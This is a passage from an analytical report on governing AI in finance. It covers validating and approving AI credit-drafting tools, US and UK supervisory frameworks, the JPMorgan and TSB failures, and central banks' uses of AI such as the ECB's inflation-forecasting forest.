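Validation is testing by people independent of those who built the model. For a default model, validators examine its design and data, then compare its predictions with what borrowers did. For the drafting tool, they might run it on 200 past applications that experienced officers have already checked, and count the papers that contain a serious error. If they find none, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence (roughly three divided by the number of files tested). On 7,500 papers a year, that rate would mean about 110 serious errors.

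A committee, or a single manager for a less important tool, then approves the tool, refuses it, or sets conditions, for example limiting it to loans below £5 million. After the launch, the bank tracks a few measures, such as the share of figures that officers correct, and sends the tool back for re-approval if these worsen or someone changes the tool.

A new use also counts as a change, even if the model stays the same, as the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out. If the lending department lets its drafting tool send emails to applicants, the tool needs new approval.

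### Variable output, supplier updates and linked models

A conventional default model gives the same estimate whenever it receives the same figures. A language model might treat the bakery's warehouse sale correctly nine times out of ten and count it as regular income the other time. A validator who ran that file once would miss the problem 90% of the time. Ten runs would reveal it 65% of the time, and 29 runs would reveal it 95% of the time. Running all 200 test files 29 times produces 5,800 papers, so software has to compare their figures with the correct ones, and people read only the papers whose figures differ.

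Many banks use models that run on a supplier's computers. If the supplier replaces the model, the bank is using one it hasn't validated. Sometimes the bank has no contract with the company that made the change, because its software vendor built the product on another developer's model. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks add contract terms on material changes to AI functions. A small bank may have little power to negotiate with a large developer, but it can rerun its test files every night and investigate any sudden difference in the results.

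The drafting tool may also combine several models, such as one that reads scanned accounts, one that finds the relevant lending policies and one that writes the draft. If each handles 98% of files correctly and their errors are independent, all three will be correct on only about 94% of files. Improving one model can also make the tool worse, for example if a new reading model labels one-off income differently but the writing model's instructions still refer to the old label.

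In June a working group of the AI Consortium proposed managing the whole system, according to the Bank of England's minutes. Banks would test the system end to end as well as testing each part, since suppliers update the parts separately. If three models each change four times a year and a full validation takes six weeks, validating every change would take 72 weeks of work a year. The bank would have to keep some versions fixed or accept a shorter test for most changes.

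### What the American rules cover

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but gives banks more freedom. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new guidance drops the call to review each model at least once a year and sets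 no other interval. Validation should generally come before a model's first use, but an urgent business need may justify using the model sooner, with extra limits or closer monitoring.

The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents from the guidance. In a footnote, they call these technologies "novel and rapidly evolving" and say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. The guidance therefore covers a default model built from decision trees, but not the language model that writes the credit paper around its estimate. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, the agencies said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including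 generative AI and agents.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. Examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers according to seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how much the system does on its own. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. The bakery's drafting tool would probably belong in the second tier, even though an officer makes the decision.

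Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the OCC also considers whether reviewers have the capacity to do their job, and warns that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. By that standard, the officer who clears 30 files a day provides weak oversight.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, but examiners are still asking questions. Reuters reported in October that the three agencies wanted to know what limits banks put on agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). American banks have no detailed rule to follow on generative AI, but they need answers to these questions.

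### Britain's principles and the high-risk label

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a broader approach in *SS1/23* (2023), which came into effect in May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that reduce the remaining risk. They apply to all models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought them, but only at firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. This leaves out many smaller banks.

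Members of the AI Consortium complained in June that firms often have to class generative AI as high-risk under these principles, which makes it hard to keep controls proportionate. A bank that classed every tool this way would give its meeting summariser the same six-week validation as its credit tool. The members suggested letting mitigating factors lower a rating if the bank had strong governance and clear limits on what the system could do. One member doubted that complexity alone should determine the rating, though generative AI's unpredictable output raised problems that earlier complex models had not.

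Many of these members work for firms that would save money under lighter controls, and the minutes do not record how many systems firms have classed this way. The banks' own complexity scales may also cause some of the difficulty. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), which responds to comments on the draft principles, lets firms choose the factors they use to measure complexity. A bank that gives heavy weight to randomness and opacity, and little to what a tool is for, will put almost any language model at the top of its scale.

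The OCC's emphasis on consequences is a better starting point. It observed that a simple agent able to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Banks should be more cautious about lowering a system's risk rating for mitigating factors. For example, before a bank lowers a credit tool's rating because an officer reviews every paper, it should plant errors and measure how many the officer catches.

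### Who answers for an AI system in Britain

Since 2016, UK banks have had to tell regulators which senior manager is responsible for each important part of the business. Under this senior managers regime, regulators can fine or ban a manager if the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to give responsibility for its model risk procedures to the most suitable senior manager or managers.

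No senior manager role exists specifically for AI. For the drafting tool, the head of lending might be responsible for how staff use it, the chief risk officer for its validation and the chief operating officer for the technology. If a supplier's update makes the tool worse, each could reasonably think one of the others should have noticed. The bank can prevent this by naming one of the three in the inventory as the person who approves updates.

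In January 2026 the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The FCA published the review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), on 6 July with seven recommendations. In it, the FCA says it expects AI to move beyond assisting people to starting transactions and carrying out decisions within agreed limits.

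The senior managers regime will stay as it is, as will the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026). The law firm expects the FCA to clarify how both apply to autonomous AI. The FCA will also review which activities it regulates. According to HSF Kramer, Mills also recommended that the FCA use AI agents in its own supervision and develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage money.

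By October the FCA was acting on six of the seven recommendations, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). It will build on existing work instead of creating the new public service. It also plans a framework for agents in finance that covers their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and who is accountable.

The FCA has proposed no new rules for managers. It expects them to take reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their area and to seek expert help where needed, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. This does not settle how far a manager may rely on a supplier whose model the bank cannot inspect. TSB's failure in 2018 partly answers that question, and JPMorgan Chase's loss in 2012 shows what can go wrong when the bank builds the model itself.

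### JPMorgan's new risk model, January 2012

JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Traders in London had built up the positions for the bank's Chief Investment Office. A task force of the bank's managers and the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published reports on the loss in 2013.

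The office had to keep its value at risk below a limit. Value at risk estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day, leaving aside the very worst days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit. Staff believed that the existing model overstated the risk and had been working on a replacement. They pressed the bank's Model Review Group to finish checking the new model, and the group approved it at the end of the month. The portfolio's measured risk immediately fell by half, which ended the breach and left the traders room to take more risk.

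The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers knew this but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process, which it failed to do. One spreadsheet also contained a wrong formula. To measure how much a rate had changed, it should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which made price movements look half as large as they were. When a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet calculated a change of 4.8% (10 divided by 210) instead of 9.5% (10 divided by 105).

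The bank withdrew the model on 10 May and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The task force found some evidence that the pressure had made the reviewers work faster, and thought they may have been more willing to overlook the flaws as a result.

Exceeding the limit should have forced senior managers to decide whether to reduce the positions, but the new model removed that pressure. The model did not choose the trades, and a better one would not have made them profitable. When measured risk halves overnight while the portfolio stays the same, the bank should explain the drop before anyone relies on the lower figure.

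The American exception for urgent business needs could allow the same mistake, since a department that has exceeded its limit will see a new model as urgent. A bank should have someone outside the department judge the urgency, and keep applying the old limit to the old model's figure until the new model has been validated.

### TSB's change of systems, April 2018

After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, TSB was still paying to use the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell wanted to move it to a platform built by its own technology company, SABIS, and TSB made the move over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The customers' data arrived intact, but the platform did not work properly. Many customers could not log in, and branches and telephone lines were also disrupted. Normal service did not fully return until December.

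The law firm Slaughter and May investigated for TSB's board and reported in 2019 that TSB had chosen the end date first and planned backwards from it. When the first date, in November 2017, proved impossible, TSB set a new one for early 2018 and again fitted the work to the date. It overlapped testing stages it had meant to run one after another. The new platform ran in two data centres, but TSB's load tests covered only one. TSB also moved most of its customers in a single weekend, so they all encountered the faults at the same time.

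Keeping the Lloyds systems for longer would have cost money, but TSB put the cost of the failure at £330 million in 2018. In December 2022 the two UK regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and reported that it had received 225,492 complaints and paid £32.7 million in compensation.

The date could still have been a useful target if the board had first written down which test failures would make it postpone. Once a bank has announced a date, people tend to ask whether any problem is bad enough to stop the launch. If they have agreed months earlier on the results required for launch, such as a successful load test in both data centres, they have to show that the system is ready.

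In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 under the senior managers regime after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly. TSB's supplier SABIS had said that it was ready, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB had enough evidence for this, including evidence about SABIS's own suppliers. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that a new version is as accurate as the old one, without running the bank's own test files, would be in a similar position.

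### Faster approval without dropping the checks

Some of the delay in approving AI comes from reviewing every proposal in the same depth. Suppose a bank receives 200 proposals a year and has ten validators who each work 46 weeks, which gives it 460 weeks of validation time. If a full validation takes six weeks, fully validating every proposal would take 1,200 weeks. If 140 of the proposals are low-risk and take two days each, they need 56 weeks. Full validation of the other 60 takes 360 weeks, and the total of 416 weeks is within the time available.

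An AI tool approved through a light route still needs an inventory entry, an owner and a short test. The bank should decide which tools qualify based on facts it can check, for example that the tool cannot reach customer data, send messages outside the bank or influence a decision about a customer. Adding any of these capabilities would end the approval automatically.

Pre-approved components save time on the remaining proposals. The bank validates a particular version of a language model, a service that searches the bank's documents and a filter that removes customers' names, and then lets departments build with them. Validators need to examine only what is new and how the parts work together. But a fault in a shared component affects every tool that uses it. For this reason, the Federal Reserve's guidance recommends assessing model risk in aggregate, taking account of shared data, assumptions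 and methods.

Before replacing a tool with a new version, the bank can run both versions on the same files. Suppose the old and new versions of the drafting tool disagree on 30 of 400 past applications, and officers decide that the new one was right on 21 of them and the old one on nine. If the versions were equally good, the new one would do at least this well only about 2% of the time. The officers have read only 30 of the 400 files closely, so they should also read a sample of the other 370, because both versions may have made the same mistake.

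Staged release then exposes a few files at a time to whatever the tests missed. A plan for the new version could look like this:

| Stage | Files | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 400 applications from last year | No more serious errors than the old version |
| Side by side | Four weeks of new applications, with the old version's paper going to the officer | Officers can explain every large difference |
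| One region | 10% of new applications | Officers correct no more figures than before |
| All regions | All new applications | The old version remains available for six months |

A stage can reveal only errors that appear while it lasts, so it will catch wrong figures but miss most bad loans. The side-by-side stage also takes officers' time, so the bank might reserve it for its most important tools.

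FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examiners can distinguish controlled experimentation from unsafe adoption. A bank could more easily show that its trial is controlled if it has a written plan, sets conditions in advance and records what happens at each stage.

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one fails. It works only if the supplier still offers that version and the bank has kept its instructions and settings. The bank should set the trigger beforehand, such as officers correcting twice as many figures as usual, so that nobody has to argue for going back.

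Returning to an earlier version fixes the tool but doesn't correct the papers it has already written. If a faulty version drafts 30 papers a day for ten working days, staff have to recheck 300, and they can find them only if the bank recorded which version wrote each one. The bank may already have paid out some of the loans.

### Rushed adoption and unapproved tools

The FCA's findings of October 2026 are the most direct evidence that some firms have moved too fast. Some had started using AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When problems emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge a decision, and adding these arrangements later left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI. The FCA published these findings as examples, so they don't show how many firms are at fault. Michael Woodbridge of the accounting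 firm Grant Thornton told Reuters that banks often adopt AI faster than they can put controls in place, though his firm advises on such controls.

A less visible risk of slow approval is that staff who cannot get an approved tool may use their own. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. Microsoft has an interest in this finding because it sells AI tools to employers, and the figure is now old. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Neither survey was limited to banks.

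Banks have had the same trouble with messaging apps. Since 2021 US regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion for failing to keep records of business messages that staff sent on WhatsApp and personal phones. The firms had banned the practice, but staff ignored the ban, including some senior staff. Banning an AI tool is likely to work no better if the tool saves people an hour a day. An analyst who pastes the bakery's accounts into a personal chatbot discloses confidential data, and the officer who receives the paper does not know that AI drafted it. Because the tool is not in the inventory, the bank has not tested it and will not notice when it changes.

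This evidence shows that staff use unapproved tools, but not that slow approval is the cause. Some people would use a personal chatbot even if approval were fast, because they prefer it. A bank can test this by giving a few randomly chosen departments an approved assistant within a month while the others wait for the usual process. If visits to outside AI sites fall much further in the first group than in the others, the delay was leading staff to use outside tools, and the bank should consider that risk when it sets a time limit for low-risk approvals.

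## AI analysis inside central banks

Central banks also have to approve and check their own AI tools. Later events seldom show whether an interest rate decision was right, so staff have to catch mistakes in the analysis before the committee decides.

### From the data to the published reasons

The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates for the euro area about every six weeks. It consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the 21 national central banks. Most central banks prepare a decision in roughly the same way.

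Statisticians collect and clean figures on prices, wages, output and credit. Staff economists use models and their own judgement to forecast inflation and growth, and the ECB publishes these projections every three months. Other staff test the forecast against different models, market prices and private forecasts. Senior staff condense the results into a briefing, and the ECB's chief economist proposes a decision. Committee members then debate and decide, often by consensus at the ECB and by recorded individual votes at the Bank of England. The central bank then publishes its reasons. The ECB issues a statement the same day and, about four weeks later, an account of the discussion that does not name who argued what.

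Central banks use AI most in the early steps. The table draws on two 2025 reports by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* and *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*. Central banks own the BIS and use it to share research.

| Step | Reported uses of AI |
|---|---|
| Data | Software picks out figures that look wrong, and specialists review them |
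| Staff forecast | Models estimate current growth and forecast inflation, and others turn news articles into measures of economic mood |
| Internal challenge | Models estimate the risk of inflation being higher or lower than the forecast |
| Briefing | Language models summarise documents and draft reports and slides |
| Committee debate | None reported |
| Vote | None reported |
| Published reasons | Tools check the tone of publications and help write speeches in a consistent style |

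Individual members may still consult AI on their own. Axios' *How Kevin Warsh is rewiring the Fed* (2026) reports that Warsh, who became chair of the US Federal Reserve in 2026, has turned to AI bots for insights on current economic questions.

Only members vote, but the steps before the vote largely determine what they discuss. Suppose staff write 40 notes on risks to inflation and the briefing has room for five. If a language model ranks the note on shipping costs twentieth, members are unlikely to discuss shipping costs. A reviewer can catch a wrong number by checking its source, but would have to read all 40 notes to notice that a risk is missing.

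### The ECB's inflation model

The ECB has used a machine-learning model to help prepare its interest rate decisions since the end of 2022. Arce, Klieber and colleagues described it in an April 2026 post on the ECB's blog, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*. The model takes in figures on 60 economic variables, covering inflation expectations, costs such as wages, economic activity and financial conditions, and returns a range of likely inflation rates rather than text.

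The method is a quantile regression forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts past months into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3% or whether firms expected to raise their prices. It stops splitting groups before any falls below ten observations. To make a forecast, the tree finds the group that matches today's figures and uses the inflation that followed the months in that group.

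*Density forecasts of inflation*, by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, combines 500 decision trees because a single tree tends to fit past data too closely. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and can consider only a random third of the variables each time it splits the data, so the trees make different mistakes. Together they produce a distribution of possible inflation rates, whereas a conventional forecast gives a single number.

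ECB staff look at the range between the 16th and 84th percentiles, which should contain actual inflation about two times in three. If that range runs from 2.1% to 2.7% and the staff projection is 2.1%, the model's estimated chance of inflation exceeding the projection is about 84%, which staff would call an upside risk.

The trees learn only from past inflation rates, so they are poorly suited to forecasting a rate far above any in their data. Euro-area inflation passed 10% in late 2022, its highest rate since the euro was introduced. Lenza and colleagues found that both the forest and their conventional models had difficulty with that period.

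They tested the forest on the years 2002 to 2022, training it at each date only on data from earlier months. The table compares its typical error with that of the published staff projections, in percentage points. Headline inflation covers all consumer prices, while core inflation leaves out energy and food.

| Months ahead | Headline, model | Headline, staff | Core, model | Core, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
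| 3 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.97 | 1.65 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The model's forecasts were as accurate as the staff's at six months and slightly more accurate for core inflation at three months. At 12 months, its errors were about a fifth larger than the staff's. Staff can allow for things the model's 60 variables don't show, such as a planned tax rise or a war. The committee cares most about the 12-month forecasts, because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices.

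Lenza and colleagues also compared the forest with a combination of 500 linear models, in which each variable has a fixed effect on inflation. The forest was slightly better on core inflation at most horizons but worse on headline inflation at nine and 12 months. It beat the ECB's survey of professional forecasters at predicting current-year inflation, most clearly in the last two quarters. But the forest used revised figures, while the forecasters had only the first estimates. Lenza and colleagues concluded that the model should complement the ECB's existing methods rather than replace them.

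Arce and colleagues report that in the second and fourth quarters of 2025, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the staff projection for core inflation, and inflation came out 0.2 percentage points above the projection. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range. These results are encouraging, but random guesses would also get two directions right one time in four. The comparison also slightly favours the model, because staff produce projections once a quarter but rerun the model several times as new data arrive. Two of the model's developers helped write the post.

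Staff weigh the model's signal against other evidence. They run conventional models, survey colleagues about the risks and work out how a surprise in oil prices, for example, would change the forecast. Arce and colleagues do not give the model a set weight or describe how its results reach the Council.

Staff can trace a signal to its inputs using Shapley values, which measure how much each input moved the forecast. In 2025, wages and firms' expectations of their own selling prices moved the core inflation projections most. An economist who doubts a warning can therefore check the wage figures, whereas a credit officer reviewing an AI-drafted paper must first find the doubtful figure.

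Lenza and colleagues found that the forest model's forecasts and the staff projections tended to differ from the linear models in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.4 at three and six months. They take this as a sign that staff judgement already captures some of the patterns the forest finds. Because the two are not fully independent, agreement between the forest and the staff is weaker confirmation than agreement between unrelated methods.

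Arce and colleagues suggest that such models may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where experts make up for the limits of conventional models. The year-ahead errors are a reason to go slowly. If staff adjusted their projections to match the model, the ECB would lose the more accurate of its two forecasts and have nothing to compare the model with.

### Czech inflation and bank supervision

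The Czech National Bank has tried the same method. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (2026), a working paper, adapts the variables to a small economy that trades heavily with its neighbours. It varies the weight given to different parts of the predicted range over time, which produced better forecasts than using the mean or the median. The model also outperformed conventional linear ones. Machine learning has had less success in the Netherlands, where a range of models struggled to beat the central bank's own inflation forecasts consistently.

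Central banks also use AI to read text. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) describes MILA, the model that Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, uses to evaluate what euro-area central banks publish. After BIS researchers retrained general language models on thousands of central bank speeches and research papers, the models' accuracy at interpreting monetary terms rose from 50–60% to about 90%. At that accuracy, a model classifying 1,000 sentences would get about 100 wrong. Random errors would largely cancel out in an average, but a tendency to misread cautious sentences as promises of rate cuts would bias it.

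Joel Suss and Henry Treitel of the Bank of England tested early warning models for banking supervision in *Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning* (2019). They used confidential reports that banks had filed with regulators, and defined distress by supervisors' assessments of each bank's risk between 2006 and 2012. A random forest, a close relative of the ECB's model, predicted distress substantially better than standard regression. It still did better when they gave more or less weight to missing a troubled bank relative to raising a false alarm.

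A model that predicts bank distress is limited by how distress is defined. If it is trained on supervisors' assessments, it also learns to miss what they miss. Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity as strong less than two years before it failed, and a model trained on such ratings might have done the same. An early warning system needs data on some outcomes that supervisors did not decide, such as a bank failing or needing emergency loans.

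The Bank of Canada uses AI for a narrower supervisory task, detecting anomalies in the data that financial institutions submit to regulators. Chapman, Desai and colleagues (2026) report in *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* that the system is fully operational after several years of work. They give no error rates, but the task suits AI because a supervisor can ask the institution whether a suspicious figure is right. Chapman and colleagues are more cautious about using AI to assess a bank's risk. An opaque model could penalise some institutions because of patterns nobody can explain or justify.

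### Rules and review at central banks

The BIS report of January 2025 came from a task force of seven central banks, those of Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and the United States. It offers guidance but no adoption rates. BIS recommends treating the output of AI models as drafts that experts must review and discuss, and asking for more validation even in low-risk uses. It also recommends forbidding staff to skip proper review of AI-written documents because publication is urgent, a temptation that is strongest in the days before an interest rate announcement.

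BIS acknowledges that such reviews are often new work. If a central bank followed the advice without giving its experts more time, they would be in the same position as the credit officer who has 30 files and time to check 12.

Its advice to use only results that someone can explain is harder to follow. Staff can explain a warning from the ECB's forest model by pointing to wages and price expectations, but they can't explain as well why a language model put one risk first in a summary. Taken literally, the rule would exclude many uses that the same report lists as benefits, including summarising documents and drafting reports.

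The Irving Fisher Committee, a forum on central bank statistics hosted by the BIS, carried out the widest survey, collecting answers from 60 jurisdictions between September and November 2024. *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks* (Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of respondents already used generative AI. About 35% had a policy on using AI, so at least half were using generative AI without a finished policy. Only 5% had published one. Three-quarters restricted which AI tools staff could use, often to protect confidentiality.

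Only about a quarter of respondents had several AI applications in full production, and much of the use was therefore experimental. Respondents expected AI to affect cyber security, statistics and research more than monetary policy itself. These figures are two years old, and nearly half of the respondents were European. Central banks told the Committee that they assess AI output through human oversight and automated checks, among other methods, but Araujo and colleagues do not report how many do so or how well these methods work.

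*Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) reports a survey of Asia-Pacific institutions by the SEACEN Centre, which does research and training for central banks in the region. The Centre approached 33 institutions, and 19 replied. Seventeen said they used AI tools. Eighteen reported using AI for economic analysis, forecasting or policy analysis, one more than said they used AI at all, so the categories are probably loose. The monetary policy department used AI in nine institutions.

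Some of the institutions said they require more than one level of review for AI output, keep a human in the loop, or limit automation that the public would see. The Centre does not say how many institutions apply each control. The 14 that did not reply may use AI less or govern it less closely.

None of the three studies measured whether reviewers at central banks catch mistakes. A central bank could test this in a practice round by giving economists an AI-drafted briefing with ten planted errors, including two missing risks, and counting how many they find. The count would be better evidence of how well its human review works than a written policy.

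### More research and more shared mistakes

Generative AI lets economists inside and outside central banks produce research faster. Suppose staff preparing a briefing used to draw on 50 new papers, two of which (4%) contained a serious error. If AI raises the number of papers to 300 and the error rate stays the same, 12 will contain one. Staff can't read six times as many papers with the same care, so they will rely more on summaries, which repeat the errors.

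When several papers share a mistake, their agreement can also look like confirmation. If five papers use the same miscalculated wage series, a briefing may present their results as five separate findings. To prevent this, staff would have to trace each important claim back to its data, which takes longer than counting how many papers agree.

Language models add another error when economists use them to forecast. Text from 2025 includes the fact that euro-area inflation passed 10% in 2022. A model trained on that text may reproduce the figure when tested on forecasting 2022 from 2021 data, and the test will then make it look much better than it is. The ECB's forest avoids most of this problem because researchers retrain it for each date. A central bank can judge a language model fairly only on forecasts made before the outcome is known, so testing a year-ahead forecast takes a year.

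Chapman and colleagues also worry about deliberate fakes, which they call "counterfeit economic analysis". They suggest that central banks publish data and analysis on trusted websites and perhaps mark files so people can verify them, as banknotes carry features that are hard to copy. Criminals have already made fake videos of officials at several central banks.

Another hazard is that many institutions may depend on similar models. OMFIF's *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*, which draws on the think tank's discussions with 10 central banks, reports that the fear of firms' AI reacting alike in a crisis extends to managers of foreign currency reserves. One central bank already testing AI to monitor markets thought that crises could unfold in minutes instead of days. In OMFIF's 2025 survey, 61% of central banks said AI was not yet meaningfully supporting their operations.

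Shared models can also weaken a committee by making its members think alike. Suppose a rate decision has a right answer, and each of nine members has a 65% chance of finding it. If the members judge independently, the majority is right about 83% of the time. If they all form their view from the same AI-written briefing and vote together, the committee is right 65% of the time, no better than one member. Real rate decisions seldom have a single right answer, and members always share some information, but the example still shows how much of a committee's value comes from members who think differently.

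The same reasoning applies to the Eurosystem, which consists of the ECB and the national central banks of the euro area. If economists in 21 countries ask the same language model to interpret their data, their national assessments may reflect far fewer than 21 independent opinions.

### Confidential data

Central banks hold information that could move markets, such as unpublished forecasts and the accounts of individual banks. Staff can leak it just by asking a public chatbot for help. An employee who asks one to polish a statement announcing a half-point rate cut has told an outside company the decision before the market knows. The BIS warns that AI tools may store what users type and inadvertently reveal it to others.

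Information security was the most common worry in the SEACEN Centre's survey, named by 18 of the 19 institutions. Fourteen said that trustworthy AI requires prompts, data and training to stay in-house. A central bank that keeps them in-house gives up some of the strongest commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, and its staff have more mistakes to catch when they use a weaker model.

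Chapman and colleagues suggest that central banks pool their internal papers to train an economics model that only they could use. This would protect confidential work and spread the cost. It would also make the previous problem worse, because every participating central bank would draw on the same model, trained on the profession's past opinions. A central bank that joined would need to keep some analysts and models outside the scheme.

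### How fast central banks should change

Breeden argued in June that AI should transform how central banks work, and that they need to give this as much thought as AI's risks to the financial system. AI agents could combine figures and text from many sources to suggest what might go wrong. They might use a "digital twin" of the financial system, a simulation in which banks, investors and other participants react to one another. Breeden also wants policy frameworks, skills and institutions that can cope with more frequent surprises from the technology.

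In *AI and central banking*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2025) says that central banking is by nature careful and measured, but that central banks must adopt AI faster in their own operations. His favourite example is using AI to translate old computer code and write tests for it, which staff can check by running the program. Axios reports that Warsh has encouraged staff to use generative AI more creatively and that dozens of them are trying it in a separate test environment. According to the Miami Herald's *Warsh's AI task force could reshape Fed economic models*, Warsh has linked AI to how the Federal Reserve gathers data and reads the economy, but not to letting it influence interest rates right away.

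One argument for keeping committee deliberation at its present pace is that rate-setting committees meet on fixed dates. Under the cost-of-delay test, they would therefore gain almost nothing from a faster debate. Chapman and colleagues argue that in monetary policy, being able to show how an analysis reached its result matters much more than a small gain in speed. They would accept slower or more expensive tools if those were easier to explain.

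Emergencies are the main exception, and committees have already shown that they can act quickly in them. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve cut rates twice in two weeks, both times outside its normal schedule. At such times committees need a quick and reliable picture of the economy, which AI could help provide.

Breeden's argument is mainly about monitoring financial stability, where a danger can grow between meetings, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to, but they do conflict over how to use the time that AI saves. Suppose staff spend four weeks of a six-week cycle producing a forecast and one week challenging it. If AI cuts production to two weeks, the central bank could triple the time for challenge. It could instead produce three times as many scenarios, which is tempting because extra scenarios are more visible than the doubts that extra challenge would raise. But members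 with two days to read the scenarios would then read each one less carefully.

Members could also keep their judgment independent by writing down their own view of inflation before opening the briefing, as some of the veterinary radiologists did with their X-rays. A committee would likely benefit more from this than a single reviewer would, because members who start from different views can debate them.

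Faster analysis also affects who will be able to challenge a forecast in ten years. Chapman and colleagues point out that junior economists learn how data and policy models work by doing routine tasks, such as updating figures and running simulations, which AI can now do. They propose using the time saved for longer projects that require deeper analysis, planned over several years, but say this needs care because future policymakers also have to know a little about many subjects. That knowledge would be the main safeguard against errors in a simulation as complex as Breeden's digital twin. For example, a twin built on the assumption that depositors would leave as slowly as they did in 2008 would have shown Silicon Valley Bank surviving the week in which it failed.

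### What elected bodies can see

Central banks set interest rates independently of governments, and in return they explain their decisions to elected representatives, which for the ECB means mainly the European Parliament. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (2026), Elisa Mustacchi argues that AI complicates this arrangement without formally changing it. A person still makes the decision, but AI may have shaped which trends and risks that person considered, so the usual distinction between supporting a decision and making one is less reassuring than it sounds.

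Mustacchi wants accountability to begin earlier in the process. When AI plays a material part in an analysis, the central bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. It would not have to publish every output.

For the ECB's model, such a record could be short. It would state that the model's range lay above the staff projection in the second quarter of 2025, name the economists who examined this warning, note that the model had forecast poorly a year ahead, and show whether the warning changed the projection or the briefing. Members of the European Parliament could then ask why the ECB had followed a warning or ignored it.

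One objection is that central bank forecasts were never transparent, because staff have always adjusted them by judgement, and an economist's hunch may be harder to reconstruct than a calculation by 500 decision trees. This is a fair defence of the ECB's model, whose results staff can reproduce and break down by cause. It is a weaker defence of a language model that drafts briefings, because an economist can answer questions at a hearing, while the supplier may have replaced the language model by then.

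Breeden's plans would make the record longer because they include combining many sources and generating scenarios, which Mustacchi considers among the most consequential uses. If 200 AI outputs fed into one forecasting round and each entry took 15 minutes, the record would take 50 hours of staff time. The central bank could limit the record to outputs that changed the projection, the list of main risks or the options put to members. Someone outside the team that used the AI should decide which outputs qualify.

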